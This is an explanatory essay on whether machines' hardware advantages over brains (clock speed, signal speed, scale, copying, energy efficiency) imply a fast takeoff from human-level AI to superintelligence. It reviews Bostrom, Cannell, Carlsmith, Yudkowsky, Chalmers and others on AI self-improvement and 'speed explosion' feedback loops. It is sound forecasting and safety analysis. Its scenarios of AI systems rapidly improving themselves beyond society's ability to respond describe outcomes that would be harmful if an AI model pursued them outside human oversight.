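# Does the hardware superiority of machines over brains support a fast takeoff to superintelligence?

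## The argument from faster hardware to a fast takeoff

A takeoff is the transition from artificial intelligence (AI) that roughly matches human thinking to superintelligence, which far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. Writers' estimates of how long this would take range from minutes to centuries. One argument for a fast takeoff is based on hardware. Transistors switch far faster than neurons fire, engineers can build a computer the size of a warehouse, and a program that runs on one machine can run on a thousand others. Proponents argue that once an AI thinks as well as a person, these advantages would make it superintelligent within days, months or a few years.

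The idea of runaway improvement in machines predates the emphasis on hardware. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than any human at all such activities would design better machines. He expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. Nick Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) estimated how much computation a brain performs, extrapolated the growth of computers until they matched it, and predicted that superintelligence would come soon after human-level AI. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) supplied much of the vocabulary of the later debate, and Lukas Gloor drew on it in *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016), an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which works on reducing future suffering. Magnus Vinding, whose sceptical book *Reflections on Intelligence* also appeared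 in 2016, responded in 2017 to a published conversation between Gloor and Tobias Baumann. Vinding's *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2018) went through Gloor's essay paragraph by paragraph. Gloor last updated his essay in August 2019.

The question matters in practice in 2026 because AI systems now do some of the work of AI research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* cites evidence that these systems can beat human experts at some research tasks with a two-hour limit, and argues that better software alone, with no new hardware, could plausibly make progress faster and faster. The older question of whether the machines' physical speed would make such a process short is still open.

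### How short a fast takeoff is

Bostrom's book sorts takeoffs by length. According to *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. In Gloor's rapid scenario, AI passes from below human intelligence to far above it in "(significantly) less than a year", and his slower alternative takes several years or even decades. An eight-month takeoff is thus fast by Gloor's limit and moderate by Bostrom's, so "fast" means little without a stated duration. Both authors care about whether people would have time to react, so a fast takeoff is one too short for society to respond. Gloor adds that even ten or twenty years would be very little time for governments and the public to prepare.

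The starting point of a takeoff is as loosely defined as its length. Vinding points out that "human-level AI" sometimes means a machine that can do most human professions and sometimes a machine with virtually all human cognitive abilities. He doubts that any system will acquire all those abilities at once, and expects machines to keep surpassing people at one task after another, as they did at arithmetic and chess. If he is right, a takeoff has no single starting date. *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* uses an earlier starting point than Bostrom does, measuring takeoff from when AI can do 20% of the cognitive tasks in the world economy to when it can do 100%. It separately estimates that getting from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any cognitive task a person can, to superintelligence will probably take less than a year, unless humanity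 chooses to go slower. Only this second estimate is comparable with Bostrom's classes.

The related terms "hard" and "soft" takeoff describe both how long a takeoff lasts and how localized it is. Brian Tomasik, in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014), uses "hard" for a takeoff in which one computer or group of computers rapidly becomes superintelligent on its own, and "soft" for one in which AI changes the whole of society more continuously. He suspects that whether a few developers would control the outcome may matter more than how long the takeoff lasts. The hardware argument, though, is mainly about duration.

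When minds run at different speeds, the length of a takeoff can be measured in calendar time or machine time. Calendar time is time as the outside world counts it. Machine time is how long a person would have to work to do the thinking that a sped-up system does in that period. Gloor illustrates the difference with whole brain emulation, a hypothetical technique for copying the computations of a particular brain onto a computer. He imagines emulations of the most productive AI scientists, copied a hundred times and sped up so that they do years of research in weeks or days. At fifty times human speed, each emulation would do roughly a year of a person's work in a calendar week. A two-week takeoff could then contain two years of machine time for each emulation. That sounds much less abrupt, but governments and rival laboratories would still have only two weeks to respond.

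### Superintelligence and the hardware under it

In 1998, Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect that far surpasses even the most brilliant people in almost every area, from original scientific work to good judgement and dealing with others. He left open what it would be made of, but excluded companies and the scientific community because he did not consider them intellects, noting that nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. Vinding replies that people together with their technology already outdo any single expert in nearly every respect, so in one sense superintelligence exists and has been growing for a long time without an explosion.

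*Superintelligence 5*, from the same reading group, summarises the 2014 book's division of superintelligence into three forms. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and is especially good at work that divides into parallel parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all, much as humans can do things that other animals cannot. For example, someone who thinks and types ten times faster finds a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten ordinary people searching in parallel find it only a little sooner than one would. According to the summary, the benefit of quality to such a search is harder to quantify.

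Of these forms, speed is the most directly linked to hardware. In 1998 Bostrom used "weak superintelligence" for an intellect with about the abilities of a human brain that merely ran much faster, and in a later postscript he reserved "strong superintelligence" for one that was also functionally superior. A large stock of computers would allow a collective form, since each copy of a program needs hardware to run on. Quality is less directly linked to hardware. Bostrom thinks that any of the three forms could eventually build the others, so a merely fast mind might design a better one, but that depends on what fast minds would discover and does not follow from their speed.

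He also separates the advantages of machine hardware from those of machine software. The hardware advantages are faster components and signals, more components, better memory and greater reliability. The software advantages include easy editing, exact duplication, memory sharing and special-purpose modules for tasks that people must reason through slowly. Copying depends on both, because duplication is a property of programs but the number of copies that can run at once depends on the machines available. The distinction matters because if a new algorithm made an AI superintelligent in a week on the same computers, the takeoff would be fast, but the superiority of transistors over neurons would not explain it.

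### Four premises and a conclusion

Neither Bostrom's paper nor Gloor's essay sets the argument out as a proof. Its steps come to this:

1. Machine hardware greatly exceeds the brain.
2. A human-level AI would turn that excess into faster, more numerous or better minds.
3. The gain would be new, because people and their tools do not already have it.
4. Thinking is what limits progress in AI.

Therefore superintelligence would follow human-level AI quickly.

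The speed of the takeoff depends on the size of each effect. Bostrom argued in 1998 that if processor speed doubled in 18 months, AIs would think twice as fast by then, even with no improvements to their software and no new learning. A few more doublings, he wrote, would produce weak superintelligence. At that rate a tenfold gain in speed takes about five years, which is a moderate takeoff by the definition in his later book and a slow one by Gloor's. A takeoff of days needs something more, such as computers that are already available when the AI arrives, or an AI that speeds up the production of its own hardware.

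Few people dispute premise 1. Vinding accepts that engineers can build enormous computers from many materials and can copy their software, but he objects that they have been using these advantages for decades.

Premise 2 is less secure. Tomasik once leaned towards a hard takeoff but changed his mind after a friend pointed out that computing power is a severe limitation for human-level minds. If the first human-level AI needs most of the computers its makers can afford, it may run no faster than a person and in few copies, however fast each transistor is, and hardware would then count against a fast takeoff. Vinding objects to the premise's use of the word "intelligence". Gloor defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, but the advantages he lists are mostly advantages in cognition. Vinding writes that if everyone woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200,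 cars would drive no faster and the supply of energy would be the same. On this view, much of what people call human intelligence lies in tools and inherited knowledge, so a faster substitute for the brain speeds up only part of it.

The objection to premise 3, the newness of the gain, is that people already think with the help of fast computers. Vinding, in *When Machines Improve Machines*, takes an example from the software engineer Ramez Naam. Intel's engineers use computers to design chips, which go into faster computers that help design the next chips, yet the company has not had runaway growth. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion*, think something would change once an AI surpassed humans at designing AI, because each improvement would then also improve the designer. Their claim and Naam's observation can both be true, because Intel's loop always had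 people in it and so doesn't show what happens when they are no longer needed.

According to premise 4, thinking is the bottleneck, the input that limits the overall pace. To test this, Vinding asks how much sooner the hardware behind AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, would have been ready if a team of sped-up emulations had worked on it. He thinks it might have been ready somewhat sooner, but hardly twice as fast, because people and machines would still have had to dig up the materials, transport them and assemble the parts. He gives no figures, and his example concerns new hardware, so it bears less on improvements to software that runs on existing chips. IEET's *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* reaches the opposite conclusion but takes the same problem seriously. It reproduces a question that circulated after a workshop on intelligence explosions, about what most limits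 the speed at which intelligence can amplify itself. The suggested answers included investment, the complexity of software and the gathering of empirical information by experiment.

### Bostrom's formula

For the pace of a takeoff Bostrom's book offers a simple equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making a system more intelligent, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the amount of this weighted effort needed for a given improvement. Since recalcitrance has no other definition, the equation is true by definition, and a forecast needs separate claims about the two quantities.

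Hardware affects both recalcitrance and optimization power. It may lower recalcitrance, because a project whose program already works can sometimes grow by orders of magnitude just by buying more machines. It may also raise optimization power once the AI does the research itself, since an AI that runs ten times faster does ten times as much thinking per month. Whether that amounts to ten times as much optimization power is the question raised by premise 4. If research also needs experiments that take a fixed time, ten times as much thinking produces less than ten times as much useful effort.

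Suppose a system's intelligence, I, grows at a rate of O/R, where O is optimization power and R is recalcitrance. If outside researchers supply a constant effort and R stays constant, I grows linearly. If the AI instead supplies the effort in proportion to its own intelligence, then O = cI, where c is the effort each unit of intelligence yields per month. With R still constant, growth is exponential and I doubles every (R × ln 2)/c months, so hardware that makes c ten times larger cuts the doubling time to a tenth. But if R rises in proportion to I, because each improvement is harder to find than the last, growth is linear again, and faster hardware increases its rate without making it exponential.

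Bostrom uses the term "crossover" for the point at which an AI's own work becomes the main source of its further improvement. He expects optimization power to rise with the AI's abilities after that point. *Superintelligence 6* illustrates how far an ordinary company is from crossover. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use, and its employees spend 0.5% of their working hours on searches. They save 0.05% of their time, and the company's next improvements come 1.0005 times as fast. This feedback is almost imperceptible, and it would become strong only if the product did nearly all of the work of improving itself.

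Bostrom concludes that a fast or moderate takeoff looks likely, though he does not exclude a slow one. The summary's author reconstructs his reasoning in ten steps and does not find it convincing. The step the author thinks most open to dispute is that a high ratio of optimization power to recalcitrance before crossover must either produce explosive growth by itself or mean that crossover is near. Bostrom also expects interest and funding to surge when AI reaches human level, but more funding does not always speed up progress. Funding for renewable energy in rich countries jumped around 1980, yet the summary's author found surprisingly little sign of this in several measures of the technology's progress. This is a single case, and the author did not look for the cause. A commenter on the summary objects more generally that the chapter gives no quantitative sense of how much optimization power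 would grow or where crossover lies, and so gives little reason to expect AI to behave differently from other technologies.

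## How much faster machines are than brains

A microprocessor's clock ticks ten million times faster than a neuron can fire. This figure, the best known in the hardware argument, comes from a list of machine advantages in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints the list in full. The list makes a good case that machine hardware exceeds the brain in several respects. The figure doesn't imply that a machine thinks ten million times faster than a person, and Bostrom never claimed that. He wrote in 2014 that the brain's total computing power still compared favourably with that of digital computers.

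### What Bostrom's figures measure

Bostrom gives neurons a peak rate of about 200 spikes a second (200 hertz) and a modern microprocessor about two billion clock cycles a second (2 gigahertz), a ratio of about ten million. Both figures describe component speed, or how often a basic element can act, but the amount of work done in each action differs greatly. A simple processor might add two numbers in one cycle, while a neuron combines signals from thousands of synapses, its junctions with other neurons, before it fires. The ratio also depends on which neurons and chips are compared. In *Brain Efficiency*, Jacob Cannell, an engineer who writes about brains and AI hardware, uses about 1,000 spikes a second and a 1 gigahertz clock, and gets a ratio of one million.

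Bostrom compares the speed of impulses along the fibres that connect neurons, 120 metres a second or less, with the speed of light, 300 million metres a second. He uses this ratio of 2.5 million to estimate how large a mind could be. If a signal has to cross the system and return within 10 milliseconds, a biological brain can fill at most 0.11 cubic metres, a ball about 60 centimetres across, while an electronic system could be as big as a dwarf planet. But a 2 gigahertz processor completes 20 million cycles in 10 milliseconds, so a machine that size would be extremely slow to coordinate relative to its own clock. Cannell adds that the fastest signals in a brain travel about 10 centimetres in the time between two spikes, and that signals in a computer also travel up to about 10 centimetres in a clock cycle. Faster signals make the faster clock usable across a whole chip, so multiplying the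 clock-speed and signal-speed ratios counts much of the same advantage twice.

The machines' advantage in number of components is mainly that they can keep adding more. A human brain has somewhat fewer than 100 billion neurons, and the skull and the body's energy supply limit how many it could hold, while a computer has neither constraint. According to Cannell's *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023), a single modern graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of parallel chip that runs most AI, contains almost 100 billion transistors, or about one for each neuron in a brain. Comparing the two counts is of little use, though, because a transistor does far less than a neuron.

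Storage is harder to compare. Bostrom notes that people can hold only four or five chunks of information in working memory, but warns that comparing this directly with a computer's memory would be misleading. For long-term memory, he cites an estimate of about one billion bits, roughly a hundredth of what a cheap smartphone holds. The 2008 roadmap to whole brain emulation by Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, which surveys such estimates, attributes this figure to the psychologist Thomas Landauer, who derived it from experiments in which people retained about two bits for each second awake. Cannell estimates what the synapses could physically store and arrives at about 10 terabytes, some 80,000 times as much. The phone therefore holds far more than a brain by Landauer's estimate but far less by Cannell's. The roadmap also lists a published estimate of 10^8432 bits, which it notes is far more than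 physics allows a piece of matter to hold.

Bostrom's last entry covers reliability, lifespan and sensors, and he gives no ratio for it. Neurons are noisier than transistors, so a brain uses several of them to encode one bit reliably, and a machine could do without some of that redundancy. Brains also tire after a few hours of work. A machine that ran all 168 hours of the week would work 4.2 times as many hours as someone with a 40-hour job. That gain doesn't require faster thinking, but it is far smaller than the ten-million-fold difference in speed.

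### The hundred-step observation

A person can name a picture, or decide whether a sound is an English noun, in about half a second. Each step takes a neuron a few milliseconds, so the brain can use no more than about a hundred sequential steps for such a task. The computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard popularized this observation, and *Computing with Structured Connectionist Networks* treats it as a constraint on any theory of how the brain computes. Bostrom also accepts it, and thinks some tasks might take only a few dozen steps.

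A conventional program can't recognise a picture in a hundred simple instructions. The brain can do it in a hundred steps because a vast number of neurons work at once, so each step contains an enormous amount of computation. A 2-gigahertz machine completes a hundred clock cycles in 50 billionths of a second, ten million times faster than the half second the brain takes. To recognise the picture in that time, the machine would have to do everything the whole brain does in one step within a single cycle. It would think ten million times faster than the brain only if it could do this, and no existing machine comes close.

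On other tasks, machines are much more than ten million times faster. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for the electrical pulse of a neuron. Calculating a single pulse then took eight hours on a hand-cranked calculator, according to the Future of Humanity Institute roadmap. The roadmap estimates that the equations require 1,200 arithmetic operations per simulated millisecond, or 12,000 for ten milliseconds. A 2 gigahertz processor that does one operation per cycle finishes those in 6 millionths of a second, nearly five billion times faster than the hand calculation. People are very bad at long arithmetic because they have to use billions of neurons, slowly and one step at a time, to do what a small circuit does directly, but they are good at seeing because the brain's parallel wiring suits the problem. The speed advantage of machines can vary by a factor of billions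 from one task to the next, so no single number describes it.

### How much computing a brain does

To compare whole systems, researchers estimate how many operations a second a computer would need to match a brain. They usually count floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers written with a limited number of digits. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. He finds it plausible that between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP per second would be enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does. He thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 would be enough, given the right software, and puts the chance that more than 10^21 is needed below 10%.

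Carlsmith relies mostly on estimates of the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce its performance. As a check, he scales up from parts of the brain that artificial systems can already imitate to some extent, such as the retina and the visual cortex. He gives these results less weight because the rest of the brain may work differently. He also derives an upper bound from the brain's energy supply and the minimum energy that computation requires. Carlsmith is a philosopher by training and says the numbers "should be held lightly". He also warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards lower figures.

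The roadmap's most likely range is far higher, at 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP per second, as reported in Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012). That is a thousand to ten billion times Carlsmith's 10^15. Most of the gap arises because Carlsmith estimates how much computing power would be enough to do the brain's tasks by any method, while the roadmap's figures are for emulating a particular brain, including its inner workings. Sotala points out that an AI designer can use any algorithm that works, whether or not it resembles biology, so an AI may need much less computing power than an emulation.

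The spread within the roadmap's own range comes from how much biological detail an emulation has to include. A network of simplified spiking neurons needs 10^18 FLOP per second. A model of the electrical currents in each small segment of each neuron needs 10^22. If the chemistry matters as well, the roadmap divides the neurons into 10^16 compartments and tracks 100 substances in each, with 1,000 operations per substance, 10,000 times a second:

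10^16 × 10^2 × 10^3 × 10^4 = 10^25 FLOP per second

According to AI Impacts (2015), participants in the workshop behind the roadmap considered these three levels the most plausible. AI Impacts also found published estimates of the brain's computing power ranging from 10^12 to 10^28. The highest estimate assumes that the brain computes with the protein units of microtubules, tiny tubes inside its cells, and that each unit switches within a nanosecond.

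Nobody knows how much of this detail an emulation could leave out. A simplified neuron model by Eugene Izhikevich takes 13 operations to simulate a millisecond, compared with 1,200 for the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, yet it reproduces 21 features of how real neurons fire, while the equations reproduce 19. If such shortcuts work throughout the brain, the higher estimates are far too high. Testing the shortcuts requires recordings from living brains. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) report that electrical probes can now record several thousand neurons at once, up from a few hundred at the time of the roadmap, but this is still a minute fraction of a human brain.

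Part of the apparent disagreement in this literature comes from the use of different units. The roadmap lists an estimate by the roboticist Hans Moravec as 10^14 computer instructions per second. Sotala converts Moravec's figure to 10^11 floating-point operations per second, but warns that there is no reliable way to convert between the two units.

### What the estimates imply for thinking speed

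Dividing a machine's operations per second by a brain's gives a rough ceiling on how many times faster than the brain the machine could think. Carlsmith mentions two useful examples. The V100, a chip that cost about $10,000, performs about 10^14 FLOP per second, and Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that cost about $1 billion, performs about 4×10^17. The table assumes suitable software, enough memory and work that divides perfectly among the processors.

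| FLOP per second to match a brain | V100 chip | Fugaku supercomputer |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 (Carlsmith, low end of plausible range) | 10 times faster than a brain | 40,000 times faster |
| 10^15 (Carlsmith, more likely than not enough) | 10 times slower | 400 times faster |
| 10^17 (Carlsmith, high end of plausible range) | 1,000 times slower | 4 times faster |
| 10^18 (Future of Humanity Institute, spiking neurons) | 10,000 times slower | 2.5 times slower |
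| 10^22 (Future of Humanity Institute, electrical detail) | 100 million times slower | 25,000 times slower |

The transistors in these machines switch millions of times faster than neurons fire, whether or not the whole machine is faster than a brain. If Carlsmith's central estimate is right, a V100 would take five seconds to name a picture that a person names in half a second. Both machines are several years old, and *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* puts a high-end GPU at about 10^15 FLOP per second, which would match that estimate for the brain. But the uncertainty about the brain's computing power is much larger than the difference between one generation of chips and the next.

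The assumption that machines have enough memory is a weak point. Carlsmith warns that operations per second are often not what limits AI systems or brain models, and that his figures alone aren't enough to determine which actual computers would match a person. Cannell estimates that a 2021 GPU had enough processing power to run a brain-sized network at the brain's speed, but less than a thousandth of the memory. Reading all the network's connections once, over the 3 centimetres between the memory and the processor, would use almost 3 kilojoules, he calculates, so doing it 100 times a second would take about 300 kilowatts. The brain runs on about 10 watts because its synapses store the connections where they use them.

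In 2005 Izhikevich simulated a model with as many neurons as a human brain on 27 processors, each with a 3 gigahertz clock. By Bostrom's measure those processors were 15 million times faster than neurons, but they took 50 days to simulate one second of brain activity, so the model ran about four million times slower than a brain. This case is extreme because Izhikevich lacked the memory to store the connections, about 10,000 terabytes, and had to regenerate them at every step. The Future of Humanity Institute roadmap also describes a simulation of 8 million simple neurons on 4,096 processors that ran only ten times slower than real time. It attributes the slowness of most simulations to scientists' tendency to build the largest model their computer can finish in an acceptable time. When they get faster hardware, they often build a larger model that runs at about the same speed.

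The same choice would face the builders of an AI, and it depends partly on whether the extra computing power is serial or parallel. Sotala explains that a mind with twice the serial power, meaning that it could do each successive step in half the time, would think twice as fast. Chips have mostly been gaining parallel power, which helps only with work that divides. Amdahl's law gives the speed-up from n processors when a fraction f of the work can be divided among them:

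speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

By Amdahl's law, if 95% of a task can be split among processors, 1,000 processors complete it about 20 times faster than one would, and if 99% can be split, about 91 times faster. The reply to Amdahl is that people usually give extra processors bigger problems, in which more of the work can be split. Sotala therefore thinks that extra parallel power might give a mind something like a larger working memory, even where it added no speed.

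Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long argued that takeoff could be extremely fast, puts more weight on serial speed. He argues that a fast serial processor can imitate a parallel one by doing its operations in turn, but slow parallel elements can't imitate a fast serial processor. A skilled enough designer who could run a billion operations in sequence each second, compared with the brain's hundred, should therefore be able to build general intelligence with fewer operations in total. Cannell answers that physics favours parallel circuits. A chip with 100 billion transistors wastes nearly all of them if it executes one instruction at a time, and the systems that have brought AI closest to human abilities are highly parallel networks, simulated on GPUs, in which information passes through few steps in sequence. This describes current AI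 well, but it doesn't refute Yudkowsky's claim, which concerns designs that nobody has built yet. His claim is still a conjecture about algorithms, and no measured thinking speed supports it.

### Output speed and whole tasks

Language models allow a more direct comparison, because they and people both produce words. Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an English word averages about one and a third tokens. Someone speaking at 150 words a minute therefore produces a little over 3 tokens a second. A model that produces 100 tokens a second is about 30 times faster at output, and on a specialised chip that produced 1,000 tokens a second it would be about 300 times faster. For its advantage over human speech to match the ratio of component speeds, it would have to produce 33 million tokens a second.

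The speedup also depends on the human baseline. The same 100 tokens a second is more than 110 times faster than typing at 40 words a minute. But speaking and typing speeds don't measure how fast people think, and many models write long passages of reasoning before they answer. At 100 tokens a second, a model that writes 9,000 tokens of reasoning and then a 300-token answer takes 93 seconds. Someone who already knew the answer could say it aloud in about 90 seconds, so the model would have no speed advantage. If the person had to think for an hour first, the model would finish about 40 times sooner.

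Let r be the number of tokens a model produces in a second, and k the number it needs to do what a person does in one second of work on the task. The model's thinking speed is then r/k times the person's. Faster chips raise r. The value of k depends on the model and the task, and it rises whenever the model takes a wrong turn and has to start again. Doubling r gains nothing if k also doubles. Waiting for a program to run or a web page to load adds time that neither quantity covers. Measuring how fast a model thinks therefore requires timing it against a person on the same task, finished to the same standard, because a benchmark of tokens per second measures only how fast it writes.

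Go offers a similar comparison for learning. Yudkowsky cites AlphaZero, which surpassed all accumulated human knowledge of the game after about a day of playing against itself. Carlsmith reports that its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, trained on about 5 million games, which would take a person playing ten games a day nearly 1,400 years. In calendar time, these systems learned far faster than people do.

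Cannell objects that AlphaZero needed about 5,000 specialised chips and far more games than any human expert plays in a lifetime to reach its level of play, so it was no better than a person at learning from each game. He also argues that Go suits machines unusually well because its rules are so simple that a small, fast network can predict everything that happens on the board, and most of a human brain's capacity is wasted on it. For a task that needs a network as big as a brain, the machine would have to do far more computation at each step and would lose much of its speed. The Go result is strong evidence that machines can compress centuries of practice into a day when they can generate the experience themselves on fast hardware, but much weaker evidence that they can do so when each attempt takes time in the outside world.

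### Whether the brain is near the limits of efficiency

Cannell's main argument is about how much hardware can still improve once AI matches the brain. If brains used a million times more energy than necessary, computers could improve about a millionfold after that point. This would take perhaps two decades at recent rates, and an intelligence explosion might make it much faster. If the brain is already close to the practical limits, most of the available improvement will have happened by the time machines match its efficiency, and takeoff will be slower.

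Landauer's limit says that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature of the surroundings. At room temperature this is about 0.02 electronvolts (eV). Cannell argues that a device working at that limit would make errors constantly, and that reliable switching takes about 1 eV. A synapse does something like a multiplication, which he estimates would need about 6,000 eV at the higher levels of precision found in the brain. After adding the energy needed to send signals along the brain's wiring, he concludes that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the energy limit for a computer of its size.

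The reply *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (DaemonicSigil, 2023) disputes each step. A device can in principle recover part of the energy that represents a bit when it erases the bit, so greater reliability need not produce more heat. Digitally multiplying two 8-bit numbers erases 16 bits. The minimum energy for this is less than 0.32 eV, and computers need not multiply in the brain's analogue way. Moving information also has no minimum energy requirement, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy. Superconducting wires would be a practical step towards moving data with less energy, and some superconductors already work at the temperature of liquid nitrogen.

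Cannell replied in the comments that he had meant conventional computers, which lose the energy of each bit they erase, and he agreed that he should say so more carefully. This changes his claim from one about the laws of physics to one about engineering. Yudkowsky had estimated that the brain is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit. If the brain performs 10^14 synaptic operations a second on 10 watts, as Cannell assumes, each operation uses about 600,000 eV. A millionfold gain in efficiency would reduce that to 0.6 eV, which is slightly above DaemonicSigil's minimum for a multiplication and one ten-thousandth of Cannell's practical figure. Roughly the improvement Yudkowsky had in mind is therefore possible under thermodynamics, but no conventional chip could achieve it.

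Specialists whom Open Philanthropy interviewed for Carlsmith's report partly support each side. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), Riedel, a physicist, considers it very unlikely that the brain's computation is anywhere near Landauer's limit. He mentions biological systems that use billions of molecules to communicate about five bits. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert says that the brain's huge energy use creates a presumption that evolution has highly optimised its efficiency. He also says that contemporary statistical physicists regard reversible computing, the main proposal for getting below the conventional limit, as a "non-starter". These views are compatible, because evolution may have made very good use of cells and salt water and still ended up far from what physics allows.

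Even if Cannell is right about efficiency, engineers don't have to keep to the brain's power budget. A brain is limited by the food its owner eats and the heat the body can shed, while a data centre can buy electricity and pump in coolant. Cannell estimates that a GPU with about the brain's processing power used some 300 watts in 2021, compared with the brain's 10, and engineers built such GPUs anyway. He also calculates that an artificial brain with memory and processing combined in each synapse would use about 10 watts at the brain's own speed. If its clock ran a thousand times faster, it would use about 10 kilowatts and give off about as much heat per unit of surface as a current GPU, which engineers know how to cool. At a million times the brain's speed, it would use 10 megawatts and become hotter than the surface of the sun. Its builders could spread it out to cool it, but the longer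 wires would use more energy and delay the signals.

Nobody has built such a machine, and the figures are one engineer's estimates. They show that even if the brain is at its limit of energy efficiency, a machine could think a thousand times faster, so long as its owners pay for the power. Cannell's argument addresses a separate question in the takeoff debate, whether hardware can keep getting dramatically better once AI arrives. A commenter on *Brain Efficiency* doubts that a takeoff needs better hardware, since an AI might improve its algorithms on the chips it already has. Cannell expects only limited gains from better algorithms because he thinks the brain's software is reasonably efficient too, but he admits that this part of his case is "softer and less quantitative".

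## Whether faster thinking produces greater intelligence

If AI systems designed their own chips, every gain in chip speed would also make the designers faster. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff worked through this feedback loop in a 1985 article, and Yudkowsky summarized it in a few lines in 1996. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers calls it a "speed explosion". In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), Marcus Hutter, who works on the mathematical theory of AI, considers it the most compelling argument for runaway progress. But the loop only makes machines faster, and a takeoff to superintelligence requires them to become more intelligent.

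### The four-year series

Suppose that computers double in speed with every two years of design work. When AIs that think at human speed take over the designing, their first doubling takes two calendar years, just as it took people. The AIs then run twice as fast, so they do the next two years of work in one calendar year. The doubling after that takes six months, and the next takes three:

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

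The sum stays finite because after each doubling the time left equals the time that doubling took. An unlimited number of doublings therefore fits into four calendar years, although each takes two years of machine time. Most of the speedup comes at the end. After three and a half years the AIs are only eight times as fast as people, and they reach a thousand times human speed about a day and a half before the four years end.

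Chalmers also considers designers that become both faster and more intelligent. In his example, each generation needs two years of its own working time to build a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. If the successors were more intelligent but no faster, doubling the original intelligence would take eight generations, or sixteen years. Because speed also doubles with each generation, the eight generations take just under four years. He considers it logically possible for an explosion in speed to happen without one in intelligence, and vice versa.

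### What the series takes for granted

The terms of the series can halve only if the whole design cycle speeds up, including the testing and manufacturing of chips. Hutter imagines AIs supplying blueprints for machines that make better computers and better machines, with less and less human involvement. If any stage took a fixed amount of time, no term could be shorter than that stage.

Each doubling must also take the same amount of work as the last, which hasn't been true of chips. *Summary against the singularity hypothesis* notes that fitting more transistors into the same space becomes more expensive, more physically difficult and more energy-intensive. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that keeping up the usual rate of improvement took about eighteen times as much research effort in the mid-2010s as in the early 1970s, or roughly 14% more work for each two-year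 doubling. The industry kept to its schedule by hiring more researchers.

The third requirement is that no physical limit stops the process. Chalmers accepts that the laws of physics rule out infinite speed, but he doubts that human brains are near the limit. He thinks the process could still take both speed and intelligence far beyond human levels.

Yudkowsky later gave up on this version of the argument. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he observes that the speed at which processors perform sequential steps had almost stopped increasing by about 2008, so newer chips need not make a designer think faster. He also expects better algorithms to matter more than speed, and thinks an AI would spread onto existing computers rather than wait for factories to make new chips.

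### The fast thinking dog

Even a speed explosion might not make a mind smarter. Under Chalmers's definitions, a system that only becomes faster does not become more intelligent. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016) adapts an idea from the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge to argue that a dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess. Walsh agrees that faster computers have helped AI, for instance by letting it learn from more data. But human intelligence also depends on many years of experience and training, and he doubts that a higher clock speed can replace them.

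Roman Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, points out that most intelligence tests are timed, so a faster mind would score higher. This is true of people who run out of time, but a dog couldn't answer the questions however long it had. Yampolskiy also argues that a dog's brain is a neural network much like ours and might learn to play a decent game of chess with thousands of years of training. He cites people who are missing most of their brain but have nearly normal abilities, which suggests that brain structures are more general than they look. He considers Walsh's argument speculation until someone speeds up an accurate simulation of a dog.

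Yampolskiy also compares the dog to the Intel 286, an early processor that was too slow to recognise live speech but could do so if sped up. The comparison assumes that the speech-recognition program already exists, so the processor only needs to run it fast enough to keep up with the speaker. More time may not help a dog that can't represent the rules of chess. Yudkowsky gives the example of a person who can't understand linear algebra. If immortal and never bored, that person could in principle simulate the mathematician John von Neumann by hand on an endless paper tape, but would still not understand linear algebra.

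The takeoff argument starts with an AI that already thinks as well as a person, so it doesn't conflict with Walsh's point about dogs, which is probably right. In *AGI Safety Literature Review*, Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) reply that the possibility of brain emulation undermines his argument. An emulated chip designer can already design chips, and a faster one would produce more designs in the same time. They add that an AI with more powerful mental representations might also surpass people in the quality of its thinking, but this would take better software, which a faster clock doesn't provide.

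Chalmers agrees that emulation alone would not lead beyond human intelligence, because making a copy of a brain more accurate does not make it smarter than the original. But he thinks fast emulations doing research might find another route to greater intelligence much sooner than people would, in which case speed would contribute indirectly.

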